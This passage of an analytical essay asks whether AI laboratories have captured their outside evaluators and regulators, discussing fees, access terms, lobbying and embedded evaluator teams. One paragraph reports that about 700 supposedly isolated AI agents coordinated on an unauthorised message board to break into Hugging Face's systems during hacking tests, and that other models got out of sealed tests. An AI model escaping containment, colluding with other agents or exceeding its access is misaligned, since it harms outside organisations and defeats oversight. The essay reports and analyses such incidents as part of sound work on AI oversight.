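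Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, while the nonprofits Anthropic is talking to would use their own funds. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. That relationship conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, which says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and should accept no payment that depends on what they find. Accenture may do honest work, but if Anthropic is unhappy with it, Accenture could lose the joint business as well as the fee.

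Access matters more than money for an evaluator that takes no fees. Ruth can get her salary from a foundation, but only the laboratory can let her see the model. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Even if neither company cuts anyone off, an evaluator who knows that others want the same access may decide to be less critical.

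Moves between government and AI companies are well documented. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who had criticized the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, who then led the US Senate, left to work on policy at Microsoft. Birhane and colleagues counted ten revolving-door cases, six of them American, in their 100 articles.

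Tabakovic and Wollmann checked whether patent examiners favour the firms that later hire them. Nobody has done the same for AI evaluators and the laboratories. A similar test would be difficult because there are only a few dozen reports, written by a handful of evaluators about a handful of laboratories.

People also move from evaluators to laboratories without becoming friendlier to their new employers. Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, and Tomek Korbak, then at UK AISI, led a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. Both then went to OpenAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed them and a third employee in October 2026. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni and Korbak believe it dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

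OpenAI disputes this. If the two men are right, their account is among the most direct evidence so far that a laboratory has punished people for helping its evaluators, and the punishment would affect many more than three people. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. But dismissed employees and their former employer both have reasons to give accounts that favor themselves, and outsiders can't yet check either one.

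### Where laboratories and safety groups part company

Disputes where a company's interests conflict with the usual arguments for safety are more informative about capture than cases where laboratories and safety groups want the same thing.

| Dispute | Laboratories | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), which would have made developers take precautions against catastrophes | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then gave it cautious approval | The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it |
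| A proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | OpenAI had asked for federal relief from state rules; Amodei opposed the ban | Several campaigned against the ban |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted companies that followed federal or European rules to count as compliant | Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored it |

In each dispute, safety groups took a position that OpenAI disliked, which would be hard to explain if the industry as a whole had captured them. Anthropic's position was closer to theirs every time, so capture by Anthropic is more plausible. But many of Anthropic's founders shared the safety groups' worries before they had a company to protect, and that would produce the same pattern even without capture.

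SB 1047 is also one of the clearest examples of a laboratory changing the text of an AI bill. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to sue a company before any disaster had happened. In August the legislators removed the agency and narrowed the power to sue. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

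This meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The company acted deliberately and probably caused the change, but whether the change made the bill weaker or better depends on whether one thinks early lawsuits would have prevented disasters or punished harmless mistakes. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill, as OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted. Some academics and members of Congress had also opposed it, and nobody has shown whose opposition influenced him.

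By 2026 people at the laboratories were funding opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund with tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies", whose founders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Two companies spending against each other are less able to capture a legislature than an industry that agrees, as Peltzman's version of Stigler's theory would predict. Sacks might still call Anthropic's donation an attempt to buy regulation.

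Public positions can also mislead. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety. Such rules could be stricter than any state law passed so far, or they could be weak and override stronger state laws, and a company might support "regulation" with either in mind. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

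In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for developing dangerous models. The company had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change suited Anthropic's commercial interests and removed what many people had considered the policy's main protection.

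When Anthropic changed its scaling policy, it was changing its own rules, so this wasn't regulatory capture. But voluntary policies can influence the law. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that company announcements like the original scaling policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. If legislators copy a company's promises into law, the company can weaken the next law by weakening its promises first.

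The change could also help test whether Anthropic influences the safety groups. Many of them had argued for years that a laboratory should commit in advance to stopping. A researcher could compare what each group wrote about such commitments before and after February 2026. If groups with close ties to Anthropic came to think that pausing alone was pointless soon after Anthropic did, while equally worried groups without such ties did not, that would suggest influence. Anthropic argued that a careful company which stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones, so the researcher would also need to check whether the groups had found that argument weak when somebody else made it.

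For now, the charge of strict capture is unproven, because none of these cases meets the whole standard. The laboratories have tried to influence legislation, sometimes successfully, but so have most industries. American governments have also made few binding rules about AI safety so far, which leaves little to capture. The laboratories may have caused this lack of rules, but public indifference, partisan disagreement and honest doubts about the danger could also explain it.

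### Bad news that evaluators have published

If laboratories controlled evaluators through access, evaluators' reports should contain little that seriously embarrasses the laboratories. But METR's August 2026 report seriously embarrassed OpenAI. The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while their hacking abilities were being tested. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

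METR investigated alongside Redwood Research, and Tom's Guide reports that METR later investigated incidents at Anthropic, whose models had got into outside organisations' real systems from tests that were meant to be sealed off. An evaluator afraid to criticise laboratories would have avoided this work.

But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it quiet. A company in that position may gain from inviting a respected outsider, because people will believe the outsider's account more readily than its own. The report is good evidence that METR will describe a known failure candidly, but weaker evidence of what would happen if METR discovered a failure that nobody else knew about and the laboratory wanted to keep it secret.

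Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they worried about trade secrets. That worry is legitimate, since facts about how a company trained a model can be valuable to its competitors. But the same facts can be necessary for judging the danger, and an evaluator who has to leave them out may be unable to explain her conclusion. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations.

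If an evaluator's report doesn't mention a model's training, the evaluator may have found nothing wrong, or the laboratory may not have let them look. Readers can't tell which without knowing the terms of access. According to Soni, in *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*, METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope of its access and the other limits on its work. Such disclosure wouldn't prevent a laboratory from imposing bad terms, but it would let readers see them.

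### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Until then, evaluators had mostly tested models from outside, often shortly before release. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can watch it train a model and ask its staff why they made a decision. They will also spend their days with the people they are judging, and Kwak expected cultural capture under those conditions.

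Anthropic gave METR's team access in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on Reuters and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) to compare METR's arrangement with Apollo Research's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and talks with researchers |
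| Power over publication | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| The evaluator's answer to a redaction | METR can dispute it publicly without revealing what it covers | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. So if an employee told Apollo about a problem that left no documents, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

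Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators but has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. METR will choose its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one large training run and the access the two have agreed on. Goodfire, another of the four, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz considers that closer to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is odd for OpenAI to be evaluated by a company it might buy.

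Anthropic's written rules for evaluators are stricter. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR's team meets these conditions better than Accenture does. Anthropic says its other partnerships are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

All three of Kwak's mechanisms, identity, status and relationships, could affect METR's team. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. That should help METR to learn things, but it may also lead its staff to identify with Anthropic. The laboratories' researchers have status because they work on the most advanced models in the world and earn a great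 deal. Relationships existed before the evaluators moved in. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

Gyges answers the title's question with "No". An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to stand aside, and Gyges suspects that METR would too under the same rules. The comparison is fair, but evaluators are much scarcer than accountants, so they are harder to replace. A more realistic rule would keep an evaluator's closest friends and former partners off a given case.

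Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Others have pointed out that six people are very few. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, who are rotated.

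The comparison with banks should worry Anthropic's supporters for another reason. Kwak developed his theory to explain why bank supervisors were too trusting before 2008 even though they had offices inside the banks, legal powers and public salaries. If he was right, guaranteed access and independent funding would protect METR from threats but not from cultural capture.

The arrangement creates an unusual chance to test Kwak's theory. Clubic reports that METR's embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, and that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. METR therefore has two groups with similar training and friends, only one of which works inside the laboratory.

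As with supervisors stationed inside a bank, both groups could regularly rate the same anonymous files, in this case incident reports from several companies. The researchers could plant known flaws in some of the reports to find out whether growing leniency came from lost judgement or from expertise. To test for loyalty to Anthropic in particular, they could restore the companies' names on half of the reports and see whether Anthropic's got milder ratings when raters knew the source.

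METR presumably chose its six for a reason, so for this test it would have to pick the next team at random from those willing to go. Even then, with six people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.8 standard deviations, which is about ten times the effect that Veltrop and de Haan reported among Dutch supervisors. Several evaluators at several laboratories would have to run the same test and combine their results.

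Until somebody does, the case for cultural capture is mostly circumstantial, as it was for bank supervisors. For people like Ruth, cultural capture is still more plausible than strict capture, because it doesn't require a threat, a payment or a law.

Evaluators and laboratory staff both tend to think that AI may soon become very dangerous, but this is weak evidence of capture. Many people in the safety network believed it before the laboratories employed many of them, and some went on to found a laboratory, so the influence may have run from the field to the company. A critic would do better to examine beliefs that benefit laboratories and that equally worried outsiders reject, such as the belief that a responsible company should keep building the most powerful models so that a worse one doesn't get there first. If people came to believe this only after they started working with a laboratory,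 and the arguments for it had not improved in the meantime, Kwak's explanation could apply.
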